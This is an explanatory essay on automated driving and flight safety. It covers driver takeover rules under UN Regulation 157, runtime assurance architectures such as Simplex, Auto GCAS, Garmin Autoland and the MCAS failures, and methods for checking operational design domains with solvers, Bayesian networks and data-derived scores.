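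The takeover demand consists of a visual signal plus a sound, a vibration or both. If the driver is watching a film on the car's own screen, the film must stop at once. Within four seconds the demand must intensify and, if the car is moving, include a vibration or another signal the driver can feel. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the system starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally no earlier than ten seconds after the demand began. After a severe failure, the manoeuvre may start immediately.

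In this manoeuvre the car switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, aiming to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. It stops in its own lane or, if it can change lanes safely, in a better place such as the hard shoulder. The driver can still take control while the car slows. After stopping, the car may not set off again without manual input, and the driver can't reactivate the feature until she restarts the engine.

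The system must also check throughout the drive that someone is available to take over. It must issue a transition demand if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt. To count as available, she must have met at least two separate criteria in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, having her eyes open or consciously moving her head. Otherwise the system warns her and, within 15 seconds, issues a transition demand.

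Suppose she falls asleep just after passing these checks. If the system uses the full 30 and 15 seconds and then waits the minimum of ten, the car drives for 55 seconds before it begins to stop. At 130 km/h, that is almost 2 kilometres. The car drives itself throughout, so the delay is dangerous only if the car meets something it can't handle.

The regulation also distinguishes holding the wheel from paying attention. When a driver responds to a takeover demand by holding the wheel, the system may hand over control only after confirming that she is attentive, for instance because she is looking mainly at the road ahead. She can also take over by steering, braking or accelerating with enough force while holding the wheel. These checks should prevent a sleepy driver from switching the system off by accident, but they can't establish that she has understood what she is looking at.

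### From 60 to 130 km/h

In June 2022, the UN's forum on vehicle rules voted to raise the regulation's speed limit from 60 to 130 km/h (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2022), and the change took effect on 4 January 2023. The ten-second minimum stayed the same, but a car at the new limit travels more than twice as far in that time as one at the old limit.

| | 60 km/h | 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Ten seconds at constant speed | 167 m | 361 m |
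| Stopping at 4 m/s² | 35 m | 163 m |
| Total from demand to standstill | about 200 m | about 520 m |

The distance covered in ten seconds roughly doubles, while the stopping distance grows almost fivefold because it depends on the square of the speed. For a planned event, the faster car has to issue its demand more than half a kilometre in advance, which is easy if a map shows where the motorway ends. The maker must also base the declared top speed on the sensors' forward range.

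A car may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre. This is presumably because a car stopped in a slow queue is a nuisance, but one stopped in the middle lane of a fast motorway may cause a pile-up.

The ten seconds a driver has before the car starts braking is in the middle of the range that researchers recommend, but far shorter than the slowest response in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment. A driver who needs 12 seconds doesn't crash, because the car has already been braking for two seconds when she takes over. The greater dangers are a driver who responds promptly but drives badly, and a severe failure that leaves the car unable to protect itself during the handover.

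### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial process control, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can leave operators less prepared to take over from it. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including stepping in when the automation fails. But an operator who rarely runs the plant by hand gradually loses the skill to do so, and the more reliable the automation is, the less practice she gets. She also finds it hard to keep watching a process in which almost nothing happens, so when the alarm sounds she may not know what state the plant is in.

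The argument contains two claims that need different evidence. The first is that a person loses track of the situation while the machine is in charge, which researchers call being out of the loop. Takeover experiments support this, at least for drivers who are holding a phone or have their eyes closed. The second is that skill fades through disuse over months or years. Experiments that last an afternoon can't test this, and the claim may be weaker for motorists who still drive manually on other roads.

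Engineers can give drivers more warning. Zhang and colleagues recommend longer-range sensors, or radio links that let vehicles share hazard warnings. This would help a driver who has lost track of the traffic, but no sensor can give ten seconds' notice of a crate about to fall off a lorry. Liang and colleagues conclude that outcomes improve as the warning time exceeds what a driver needs to take over, then worsen once it becomes unnecessarily long, partly because drivers mistake an early request for a false alarm. They propose that the car predict each driver's takeover time and add a buffer.

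Such a prediction requires close monitoring of the driver. In *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, Wan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried to predict reaction times in a level 3 simulator from pupil size and eye movements during the five seconds before takeover. They could analyse only 108 of their 168 trials, from 27 of the 42 participants. A production car would need a usable estimate on every trip, even when the driver wears sunglasses. Monitoring can keep a driver awake or trigger an early stop, but it doesn't restore lost skill.

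Training is a more direct answer to Bainbridge. Zhang and colleagues think that preparing drivers would achieve more than inventing new kinds of warning. They would also ban handheld devices wherever a takeover might be urgent, and suggest a mounted display instead. The one-second gain on a second takeover is encouraging, but it came within a single experiment. Airline pilots regularly rehearse rare emergencies in simulators. Private motorists have no equivalent, and few seem likely to volunteer for one.

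The most radical solution is to stop relying on the person in the car and use a level 4 system, perhaps with advice from a remote operator. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the first global rules for fully autonomous driving set common safety requirements for automated systems. A level 4 system removes Bainbridge's problem for the passenger, but it must reach safety on its own in every situation where a level 3 car might have had the driver's help. Regulation No. 157 is a compromise between relying on the driver and doing without one.

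### Why Mercedes and BMW withdrew level 3

In December 2021, Mercedes became the first carmaker to meet the international requirements for a level 3 system, and it began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in May 2022. Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz* gives the initial speed limit as 60 km/h in dense traffic, and Mercedes later raised it to 95 km/h. American drivers could use the system only on certain motorways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph. They paid $2,500 a year on top of the cost of the hardware, according to Jacobs's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*. BMW followed with Personal Pilot L3 in the 7 Series.

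In 2026 both companies left these features out of their updated flagship models. Mercedes cited lukewarm demand and high production costs. Jörg Burzer, its chief technology officer, later conceded that Drive Pilot had come too early and that its narrow operating conditions gave customers too little benefit. Jacobs adds that Mercedes had a supply problem because it had ended its contract with Luminar, which made the laser sensors. Interia's *BMW i Mercedes wycofują się z flagowego projektu* reports that BMW called its system expensive to develop and to make compliant with regulations.

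Neither company said in these accounts that it withdrew the feature because handovers were too dangerous, and a safe product can be withdrawn because few people buy it. Caution about the fallback may still have contributed indirectly to the weak demand by helping to keep the operating limits narrow. A low speed limit shortens the distance covered during a takeover and makes a stop less hazardous, but it also makes the feature useless on a flowing motorway. This link between caution and demand is an inference that the companies' own statements don't establish.

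Mercedes is now concentrating on MB.Drive Assist Pro, a level 2 system that also works in cities and should be available to order in Germany in the first half of 2027. BMW sells a motorway assistant that works at up to 130 km/h. Drivers of both must watch the road throughout, and they can't count on a ten-second warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two other level 2 cars in situations that made them drift out of their lanes. On average, the warnings came 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before the cars left the lane, too late for a driver who had been relying on them. Moving from level 3 to level 2 therefore doesn't solve the takeover problem, and it makes the driver responsible for noticing when to take over.

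Mercedes is still pursuing level 3. It is developing a successor system called MB.Drive Pilot, which should work at up to 130 km/h, more often and in more kinds of weather. A spokesperson mentioned two or three years, but the company has announced no firm date. Burzer doesn't expect level 4 in the company's production passenger cars until after 2030.

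## When may a machine take control without being asked?

Someone who has passed out cannot respond to a takeover request. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 fighter lost consciousness while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft went into a dive. It fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021). A warning sounded in the cockpit and the student's instructor shouted over the radio, but neither woke him. He was less than four seconds from death, according to the US Air Force's Air Combat Command, when the jet rolled upright, climbed and levelled off by itself.

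The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took control of a jet without anyone's agreement while the pilot was unconscious. Under a rule like Flip-Team's, which passes control to the machine only if the person also acts, the jet would have hit the ground. But a machine with this power can also overrule an alert pilot by mistake.

### Runtime assurance

Auto GCAS is an example of runtime assurance, in which a simple, verified system checks a complex one during operation. The complex system, called the primary controller, may be a conventional program, a neural network or a person. The simple system includes a backup controller, which often can do only one thing, such as brake or pull up.

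At each step, the primary controller issues a command. A runtime monitor predicts the state the command would lead to and checks whether the backup controller could still bring the system to safety from there. If it could, the command goes through unchanged. If not, a switch replaces it with the backup's command. Once the danger has passed, control can return to the primary controller.

The monitor checks only whether a safe recovery is still possible, not whether a command is wise. A pilot may dive at a mountain as long as there is room to pull out. The safety argument therefore does not depend on how the primary controller works, and engineers can replace that controller without repeating the argument. Hobbs and colleagues still advise against the method where a simple controller could do the whole job, because a monitor and a backup add cost, parts that can fail and openings for attackers.

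### From Simplex to ASTM F3269

Simplex, an influential form of runtime assurance, came out of the difficulty of upgrading systems that have to keep running. Its developers first designed it for feedback control and radar systems. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) illustrates the difficulty with a factory whose research department finds a better production process. The line manager refuses to install it because the last attempt to change the control software stopped the line and cost thousands of dollars.

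Running several copies of the software and taking a majority vote doesn't help with upgrades. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the old version always wins the vote, and if they upgrade the majority, the new version wins even when it has a bug. Sha and his colleagues instead wanted components that could behave differently as long as they all met the same requirements. For example, an airliner's oxygen masks are a poor substitute for a pressurised cabin, but both meet the requirement of keeping the passengers alive.

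Simplex pairs an unproven controller with a trusted one. It sorts the states of a plant into operational states, mishap states (in which damage or injury occurs) and hazardous states in between. The safety margin is the shortest distance from an operational state to a mishap state.

Sha summed up the principle in the title of a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates it with two programs that sort a list, a fast one that is unverified and a slow one that is proven correct. A small verified component prevents the fast program from adding, deleting or changing items, and checks that its output is in order. If the fast program gives a wrong answer or runs out of time, the slow one sorts the list. The final answer is always correct, even if a person takes the place of the fast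 program.

A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no single correct answer. Sha instead checks the consequence, accepting any command that leaves the system in a state the simple controller can still stabilise. The Boeing 777 applies this principle. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

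ASTM International, a standards organisation, turned the approach into a standard called F3269. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) replaced the first edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017). The current edition was written mainly for unmanned aircraft but may also suit some aspects of crewed ones. It lets a human be either the primary controller or the backup.

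The standard adds an input manager alongside the monitor, switch and backup. Before the monitor uses sensor data, the input manager checks it for consistency and rejects impossible readings, such as a compass heading above 360 degrees. The standard also sets an outer limit that the aircraft must never cross and an inner trigger threshold at which the backup takes over. The space between them must be large enough for the system to detect the problem, switch controllers and complete the recovery.

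Runtime assurance covers only some situations, which the standard defines as

coverage = (states where a monitor can detect trouble) ∩ (states where a backup can deal with it)

An aircraft that detects ice perfectly but cannot escape it is not covered for ice. Designers may use the system only within its coverage, and ASTM warns them not to use it to make up for a badly designed primary controller.

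### Recoverable states

A state is recoverable if the backup can take over there and keep the system out of harm from then on. This is a stricter test than whether the system is unharmed now. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour hasn't hit anything yet, but no brakes could stop it in time.

Whether a state is recoverable depends on the backup. Suppose a car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, and its only backup is to brake in a straight line. At speed v, with braking deceleration a, the monitor must act when the remaining distance falls to

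v²/2a + v × (delay before the brakes work) + v × (time between checks)

On a dry road, the car brakes at 5 m/s². On a wet road, it manages only 2.5 m/s².

| | Dry road | Wet road |
|---|---|---|
| Braking distance from 15 m/s | 22.5 m | 45 m |
| Distance covered in a 0.5 s delay | 7.5 m | 7.5 m |
| Distance covered in 0.1 s between checks | 1.5 m | 1.5 m |
| Distance at which the monitor must act | 31.5 m | 54 m |

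The last 1.5 metres cover the distance the car travels between checks. Once the monitor orders the car to brake, the car needs 30 metres to stop on a dry road. If 30.1 metres are left at one check and the monitor does nothing, only 28.6 will be left at the next, which is too short a distance to stop in.

The calculation also assumes that the car holds its speed until the brakes work. If the primary controller were accelerating the car at 2 m/s² during those 0.6 seconds, the monitor would have to act at 35.6 metres. The monitor therefore has to predict the effect of the current command as well as measure the current speed.

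A backup must also end in a state in which the machine can safely remain. A car can stop if it has a suitable place. An aeroplane has to keep flying, so its backup may end in a circle that it can repeat without hitting obstacles.

One formula is enough for a car approaching a wall, but an aircraft among mountains has too many possible states for engineers to map them all. Auto GCAS therefore repeatedly simulates its recovery manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state during flight. Simulation works well in changing surroundings, but small errors grow as the simulated manoeuvre gets longer. Calculating the recoverable states in advance reduces onboard computation, but usually leaves out some states that are recoverable, so the backup takes over when it doesn't need to.

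In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), engineers analyse the backup controller at design time, and the system uses the results during operation to construct a set of recoverable states suited to the current context. The paper tests this approach in simulation and on a real platform, with a primary controller trained by imitation learning.

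### Shields for learned controllers

Researchers often call a learned controller's runtime monitor a shield. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Its designers can discourage dangerous actions by subtracting reward for them, but the right penalty is hard to choose, and even a well-chosen one doesn't guarantee safe behaviour in use. A shield replaces a dangerous action before the machine carries it out, and can do so during training too.

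Hobbs and colleagues regard the best way to include a shield in training as an open question. One difficulty is that a program that has always had a shield may never learn to avoid danger without one. In that case, removing the shield after training would be reckless, even if the program's record looked good.

Some shields switch to a backup, as Simplex does. Others, called filters, look for the smallest change to the command that keeps the system safe:

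choose the safe command u that minimises ‖u − u_desired‖²

If a robot's controller commands full speed towards a wall, a switch might brake hard, while a filter might allow a quarter of that speed. The filter makes the robot's motion smoother but needs more computing power and a more detailed model of how the robot moves.

The Robotarium, a laboratory where people control a swarm of small robots over the internet, uses a filter of this kind. Its staff could not realistically verify every program that users submit, so the filter alters commands that would make the robots collide. Self-driving cars pose the same problem with higher stakes. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends runtime assurance as a complement to testing and verification because realistic learned systems still cannot be completely verified.

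### Auto GCAS

The pilot is usually the primary controller in Auto GCAS. ASTM, which uses ground collision avoidance as an example, classes the pilot as an "unassured function". A licence is evidence of competence, but it doesn't cover every way a person can fail.

The system compares its simulated recovery with a digital map of the terrain. It takes control when the recovery path, plus a safety buffer, would touch the ground. A steep dive alone does not trigger it. Once in control, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. Its designers chose a single manoeuvre instead of calculating the best escape for each situation because a single manoeuvre is easier to verify and pilots learn this one in training.

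The designers' first requirement was to do no harm, followed by not interfering and then preventing collisions. The system must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly for the manoeuvre. The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* explains that the system also switches itself off when it can't verify the aircraft's attitude, meaning which way up it is. Otherwise, if the aircraft were upside down and the system hadn't detected it, "pulling up" could fly it into the ground.

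To avoid interfering, the system has to wait until an alert pilot would already have acted. A 1995 study measured when that was by having pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers measured the timing as "time available", which is zero when a recovery begun at that moment would just scrape the ground. They settled on a threshold of 1.5 seconds. An alert pilot would already have pulled up by then, so the designers don't count an activation with less time available as a nuisance.

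The pilot can interrupt the manoeuvre, start one manually, turn the system off or choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying. The system returns control as soon as the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

The undated *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. It attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to flying a working aircraft into the ground and says the system can prevent 98% of them. The saves are strong evidence, because a pilot seconds from the ground has few other ways to survive. The 98% figure is a claim about what the system can do, from an organisation that calls it "our" system. Neither figure shows how often the system took control unnecessarily.

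### Garmin's emergency Autoland

Auto GCAS controls an aircraft for a few seconds, while Garmin's Autoland takes over for the rest of the flight. It selects an airport, flies there and lands. A passenger can start Autoland with a button, or it can start by itself.

Garmin Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. McMillin's *Super King Air 200 Deploys Garmin Autoland During Depressurization* reports that a Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop with two pilots on board, rapidly lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. According to FLYING's *Garmin’s Autoland Passes First Real-World Test*, the pressure loss occurred at 23,000 feet, and Autoland activated automatically. The pilots put on oxygen masks and decided to leave it on, heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time* reports. Autoland landed the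 aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver.

Loss of cabin pressure is only indirect evidence that pilots can't fly. At that height, people without extra oxygen can lose the ability to act within minutes and may not notice it happening, so waiting for them to ask for help would be unwise. In this case, the system detected the pressure loss correctly, but both pilots were conscious, and it would have been wrong to infer that nobody could fly the aircraft.

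The mistake would have mattered more if the pilots couldn't have taken back control. According to FLYING, they were confused at first, then chose to monitor Autoland rather than disengage it because the flying conditions were complex. One successful landing shows that the system can work in a real emergency, but it is little evidence of how often it will.

### MCAS

Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the 737 MAX to adjust how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. MCAS was not a Simplex monitor, but it too could act against the pilots' wishes, by moving the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

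The original MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, although the aircraft had two. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from that sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. The pilots countered it, but it could activate again seconds later. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

Comparing the two sensors would have shown that they disagreed. MCAS could then have switched itself off, as Auto GCAS does when it can't verify the aircraft's attitude.

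### What justifies taking over

Four differences help explain why two of these systems saved aircraft and the third destroyed them.

| | Auto GCAS | Autoland | MCAS on the two flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to harm | Seconds | Minutes | No stall to prevent |
| Sensing | Switches off if attitude is unverified | Detected a real loss of pressure | One faulty sensor |
| Action | One brief manoeuvre | The rest of the flight | Repeated nose-down movements |
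| Release | When clear of terrain, or when the pilot interrupts | Pilots could disengage it | Could reactivate after pilots countered it |

A machine may take control without being asked only if harm would occur before the person could respond. If a driver needs three seconds to take over, the car should ask the driver to do so when ten seconds are left and act alone when only one is left. An unconscious pilot could not respond even in an hour, so Autoland can be justified in an emergency that lasts for minutes, but only if there is good reason to doubt that the pilots can respond. If there is time to check whether they can, the system should check before it takes over.

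Reliable sensing makes unnecessary takeovers rarer, and limiting what the machine can do makes them less harmful. A single needless pull-up may startle a pilot without endangering the aircraft, but repeated small nose-down movements can add up to a dive. Being able to take back control matters because the person may have information that the machine lacks, such as the King Air pilots' knowledge that they were conscious.

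A system can partly make up for weakness on one condition with strength on another. Autoland's action is extensive, for example, but the pilots can end it. MCAS failed all four conditions on those flights. Three cases can't prove that these conditions are sufficient, but a designer who can't meet them has a weak argument for letting the machine act unasked.

### False alarms

Pilots tend to switch off a system that keeps interrupting them, which removes its protection. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up from Auto GCAS would probably be enough to make pilots switch it off. The FAA VAIL Project adds that frequent false pull-ups could also endanger pilots by distracting or disorienting them.

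The designers of Auto GCAS responded by making it wait until the last moment to act. The same approach would work for the car in the example. A driver who likes to brake gently, at 2.5 m/s², starts braking 45 metres from a stationary queue. On a dry road, a monitor that acts at 31.5 metres will never interrupt her. If its designers assume that every road is wet, to be safe, it will act at 54 metres and interrupt her every time.

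Waiting longer to take control leaves less room for error, so the right balance between acting needlessly and acting too late depends on how much harm each mistake does. Hobbs and colleagues compare Auto GCAS with lift doors. Doors that reopen for no reason delay people by a few seconds, while doors that fail to detect a person can injure someone, so lift designers should accept many more false alarms.

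### A wrong model of the surroundings

Suppose the car's monitor assumes a dry road when the road is wet. It acts at 31.5 metres, and the brakes start to work with as little as 22.5 metres left. Decelerating at 2.5 m/s², the car is still travelling at 10.6 m/s (38 km/h) when it hits the obstacle. The software has worked as designed, but its safety proof was valid only for a dry road.

Engineers can reply by planning for a range of conditions instead of one. The monitor then predicts every path the car might take, given the possible grip, and acts if any of them ends in a collision. The wider the range, the more false alarms there will be, so it helps to measure the grip as well. (Noticing that it has fallen is a problem in its own right.)

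Damage to the machine can also make the model wrong. A failed brake changes how the car slows down, and a backup designed for the intact car may no longer work. *RSimplex*, by Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, acknowledges that physical failures can defeat the original Simplex design and proposes a version meant to withstand both physical and software failures.

Obstacles that the sensors miss are harder to handle, because a stopping-distance formula can't trigger the brakes for something the monitor has no record of. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the idea from control to perception, pairing learned perception with a separate safety component and letting the two work together. Different algorithms or kinds of sensor are less likely than identical copies to miss the same object, but they can still share a blind spot.

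### An unsafe backup

A backup can cause an accident. Hard braking may keep a car from hitting an obstacle but cause the lorry behind to hit the car. Two backups can also conflict. An aircraft might have one monitor that keeps it from hitting the ground and another that keeps it out of forbidden airspace, and climbing to avoid a hill might take it into that airspace. ASTM requires a priority scheme for choosing between available backups, such as picking the one with the lowest risk. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a single integrated system might find a manoeuvre that avoids both dangers, though it would cost more and take longer to develop.

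The backup doesn't have to be perfect if the system always keeps a safe escape route in reserve. Before each step, the backup proposes a complete route from the state the step would lead to, and the monitor checks it. If the backup can't find a safe route, the system blocks the primary controller's command and follows the last route that passed the check. Even a neural network can propose the routes, because the safety argument depends on the check. The check must be correct, which is why advocates of Simplex want the switching logic to be simple enough to verify.

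This reply works only if a safe route exists at the start and the model behind the check is sound. On a narrow bridge with fast traffic close behind, a car may have no safe place to stop and no room to swerve. A monitor can't make the car safe at that point, so it has to prevent this situation before the car enters the bridge, by slowing the car down or handing control to the driver.

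## How does a system know that it is leaving its approved conditions?

If a car's monitor is set for dry roads, the car will brake too late on a wet one. To avoid this, the car has to measure current conditions, compare them with its operational design domain (ODD) and respond if they don't match. Software handles the comparison well, but measurement is harder, and a correct measurement doesn't guarantee a good response. In April 2026, for example, a robotaxi detected floodwater ahead but still drove into it.

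### From text to logic

Engineers make a written ODD checkable by breaking it into attributes, ranges and dependencies. An attribute is a named property, such as lane width in metres, and a range limits its values. A dependency makes one attribute's limits depend on another attribute. Skoglund and colleagues give an example in Pkl, a configuration language from Apple. An ODD that includes lorries needs lanes wider than 2.6 metres, so their template accepts only widths from 2.7 to 3.2 metres.

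Pkl can reject a badly written ODD, but comparing an ODD with conditions on the road is a separate step. *VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) presents a tool that automates this comparison. Engineers describe the ODD and the current situation in structured text. The tool translates both into logical formulas and passes them to Z3, a program that searches for values that make every formula true at once. Z3 returns SAT ("satisfiable") if such values exist and UNSAT if they don't.

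The worked example is a parking assistant. Its ODD requires a space longer than 12 metres on a curve. It excludes any space that both has a puddle or snow on it and lies on the shoulder or partly in the car's own lane. The test situation is a snow-covered, 13-metre space on a curved shoulder, and Z3 returns UNSAT. If the engineer checks the situation against the requirements alone, Z3 returns SAT, so the exclusions must be ruling the space out.

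The tool can also check a single ODD for contradictions. Suppose one part requires lanes wider than 2.6 metres and another, written by a different team, requires lanes narrower than 2.5 metres. No road can meet both requirements, so the tool returns UNSAT, which reveals the mistake before anyone builds the car.

### The motorway car as a formula

The ODD of the motorway car from earlier sections fits on one line:

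barrier = true AND surface = dry AND light = daylight AND speed ≤ 60

| | Valid situation | Invalid situation |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier | true | true |
| Surface | dry | wet |
| Light | daylight | daylight |
| Speed | 50 km/h | 50 km/h |
| Result | SAT | UNSAT |

The second situation fails because the surface can't be both wet and dry. Suppose the manufacturer now extends the ODD to wet roads, but only at up to 40 km/h. The surface condition becomes a dependency:

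surface = dry OR (surface = wet AND speed ≤ 40)

On a wet road, the car is outside its operational design domain at 50 km/h but inside it at 35 km/h. An engineer can leave the speed unspecified and use the Z3 solver to find one that satisfies the formula.

Four comparisons don't need a solver, but a real ODD may have hundreds of attributes. Rafie and colleagues timed their tool on between 10 and 5,000 situations, against one ODD with six variables and another with 1,000. The total time, including translation, grew roughly in proportion to the number of situations, so the average time per situation stayed about the same. That suits an engineer who wants to check a large set of recorded drives. It doesn't guarantee a limit on the slowest single check, which a moving car needs because at 130 km/h it covers 3.6 metres every tenth of a second.

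The developers also ran 145 tests in which the translation had to match an expected output exactly. They then tried the tool on a carmaker's confidential specifications and report that it worked as intended. These tests are evidence that the tool translates correctly, but they can't establish that an ODD contains the right conditions.

### Missing values and missing words

A solver such as Z3 can assign a missing variable any value that satisfies the constraints. If the motorway car's surface sensor fails and the situation has no entry for the surface, Z3 can assign "dry" and return SAT, which means only that the car could be inside its ODD.

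A safer check tests whether the car could be outside its operational design domain (ODD), rather than whether it could be inside. The engineer combines the situation with the negation of the ODD, and the car continues only if the result is unsatisfiable (UNSAT). If the surface is unknown, the result is satisfiable (SAT) because the road might be wet, which the ODD excludes, so the car should hand over control. The two checks agree when every value is known, but only the safer one protects the car when a sensor is broken.

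Conditions missing from a list of exclusions cause a related problem. The parking assistant's ODD excludes "puddle" and "snow-covered". If the car's software labels a space on the shoulder "flooded", the space is accepted because the label matches neither word. The motorway formula would reject a flooded surface because it accepts only a dry one.

Even the motorway formula would let the car drive into smoke. The restrictive ODD excludes smoke, but the formula has no variable for it. Engineers can reduce this gap by specifying effects as well as causes. A rule that the car must be able to detect lane markings 80 metres ahead would exclude thick smoke, fog, spray and low sun without naming any of them.

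### Estimating what no sensor measures

A system can't measure some important conditions directly. A car, for example, has no sensor for how reliable its object detector is in the current light. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) estimates this reliability from the conditions that affect the detector.

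One method starts from a hazard, such as a self-parking car hitting a pedestrian hidden behind another object. A fault tree traces the hazard back through the events that could cause it, joining them with AND where several must happen together and OR where one is enough. The branches end in conditions the car can measure, such as rain, fog, light, the angle of the sun and its own speed. The method divides each condition into ranges. For example, heavy rain starts at 0.77 centimetres an hour, and the worst of five grades of fog cuts visibility to less than 60 metres.

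The fault tree becomes a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which evidence about one updates the probabilities of the others. Experts set the initial probabilities, and engineers can refine them with data. During a trip, the car feeds its observations into the network, which returns a level of confidence in the detector.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the detector misses 1% of pedestrians in dry weather and 5% in rain. It rains 20% of the time. The rain sensor responds to 90% of real rain but also gives a false signal in 10% of dry periods. When the sensor signals rain, the probability of rain is

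(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 69%

and the expected miss rate is about 3.8%. The car can compare that figure with a limit, even though it has measured neither the miss rate nor, with certainty, the rain.

The network also includes the detector's uncertainty. The software runs the detector several times with random parts switched off, and the confidence is lower when the outputs vary widely.

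Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance built a proof of concept and applied it to an automated valet parking system. This shows that the method can be built, but a confidence of 90% is useful only if the detector is correct in about 90% of the cases given that score. Testing this would take many trips in bad weather, with a reliable record of what was really there.

A program also refined the limits of the ODD using simulated drives, and some of the resulting rules conflict. For certain values of light, fog and sun angle, a car travelling at 60 km/h in rain of 1 centimetre an hour is outside the ODD under one printed rule and inside it under another. A solver like Z3 could find this overlap by searching for a situation that meets the conditions of both rules.

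### Rain that builds up slowly

A car that waits until rain crosses the limit has already left its ODD. It has to respond earlier, and how much earlier depends on the error of the sensor, the speed at which conditions are getting worse and the time the car needs to hand over or stop:

response threshold = limit − sensor error − (rate of change × time needed)

Suppose the ODD allows rain of up to 2.5 millimetres an hour and the sensor may be wrong by 0.3. The car needs about 14 seconds, ten for the driver to respond and four to stop from 60 km/h. In a cloudburst that intensifies by 3 millimetres an hour every minute, the rate rises by 0.7 in that time, so the car should request a takeover when the sensor reads 1.5. In steady rain, it can wait until the sensor reads 2.2.

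The feature also needs a lower threshold for switching back on. If it became available again as soon as the rain dropped below 2.2, a shower hovering around that figure would make the driver put down her book and pick it up again every minute.

### An ODD built from data

Experts may not know where the limits should be, particularly when conditions interact. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) derives the operational design domain (ODD) from recorded situations known to belong in it, and replaces the yes-or-no boundary with a score.

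Each recorded situation becomes an anchor point surrounded by a bell-shaped zone of influence. A new situation scores close to 1 near an anchor and close to 0 far from it. The method combines the scores from all anchors as

total score = 1 − (1 − score₁) × (1 − score₂) × … × (1 − scoreₙ)

so two anchors that give 0.6 and 0.5 together give 0.8. A situation is inside the ODD if its total score reaches a threshold. If the engineers also have examples of situations that are definitely outside, the program shrinks the nearest zones until those examples score below a set maximum.

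Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center tested the method on artificial domains shaped like rings, bananas and separate blobs, and then on an aircraft collision avoidance system. For the aviation test, they used 622,110 anchors for vertical avoidance and 385,925 for horizontal avoidance, and compared the results with a known ODD.

| | Vertical | Horizontal |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted situations that were truly inside | over 99% | over 99% |
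| The same share if the method accepted everything | 79% | 74% |
| Truly inside situations that it accepted | 59% | 46% |

The method rarely approved a situation it shouldn't have, but it rejected around half of the valid ones. The engineers had set the threshold to reject at most 10% of valid situations, but that figure applies only to situations like the recorded ones, and the recordings didn't cover large parts of the known operational design domain (ODD). A car with an ODD this restrictive would often hand over control on unfamiliar but harmless roads.

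In another test, Christensen and colleagues removed a region from the vertical ODD and checked whether the method would wrongly include it. A simpler technique, which wraps the tightest shape without dents around all the data, accepted 54.7% of the points in the removed region. The new method accepted 4.2%, and only 0.55% after the program also received examples from that region.

The score falls gradually as conditions move away from the data, so a car could slow down at one level and request a takeover at a lower one. But the score measures familiarity, and Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that unsafe conditions in the recordings stay inside the ODD. If a fleet had driven through shallow floods many times without damage, and nobody had labelled those drives as outside the ODD, a flooded road would get a high score.

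### When a sensor degrades

So far the ODD has stayed fixed during the trip while the weather changed, but the car can change too. If mud covers part of a camera, the car can no longer handle everything its ODD permits, even if the road is dry and the light is good. A restricted operational domain is the part of the ODD that the car can still handle in its present state.

Suppose the motorway car can stop at 5 m/s² after a delay of half a second. At 60 km/h it needs 36 metres, so it must be able to detect obstacles at least that far ahead. Mud then cuts its reliable range to 25 metres. The highest speed v (in metres per second) from which it can stop in that distance satisfies

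v²/10 + 0.5v = 25

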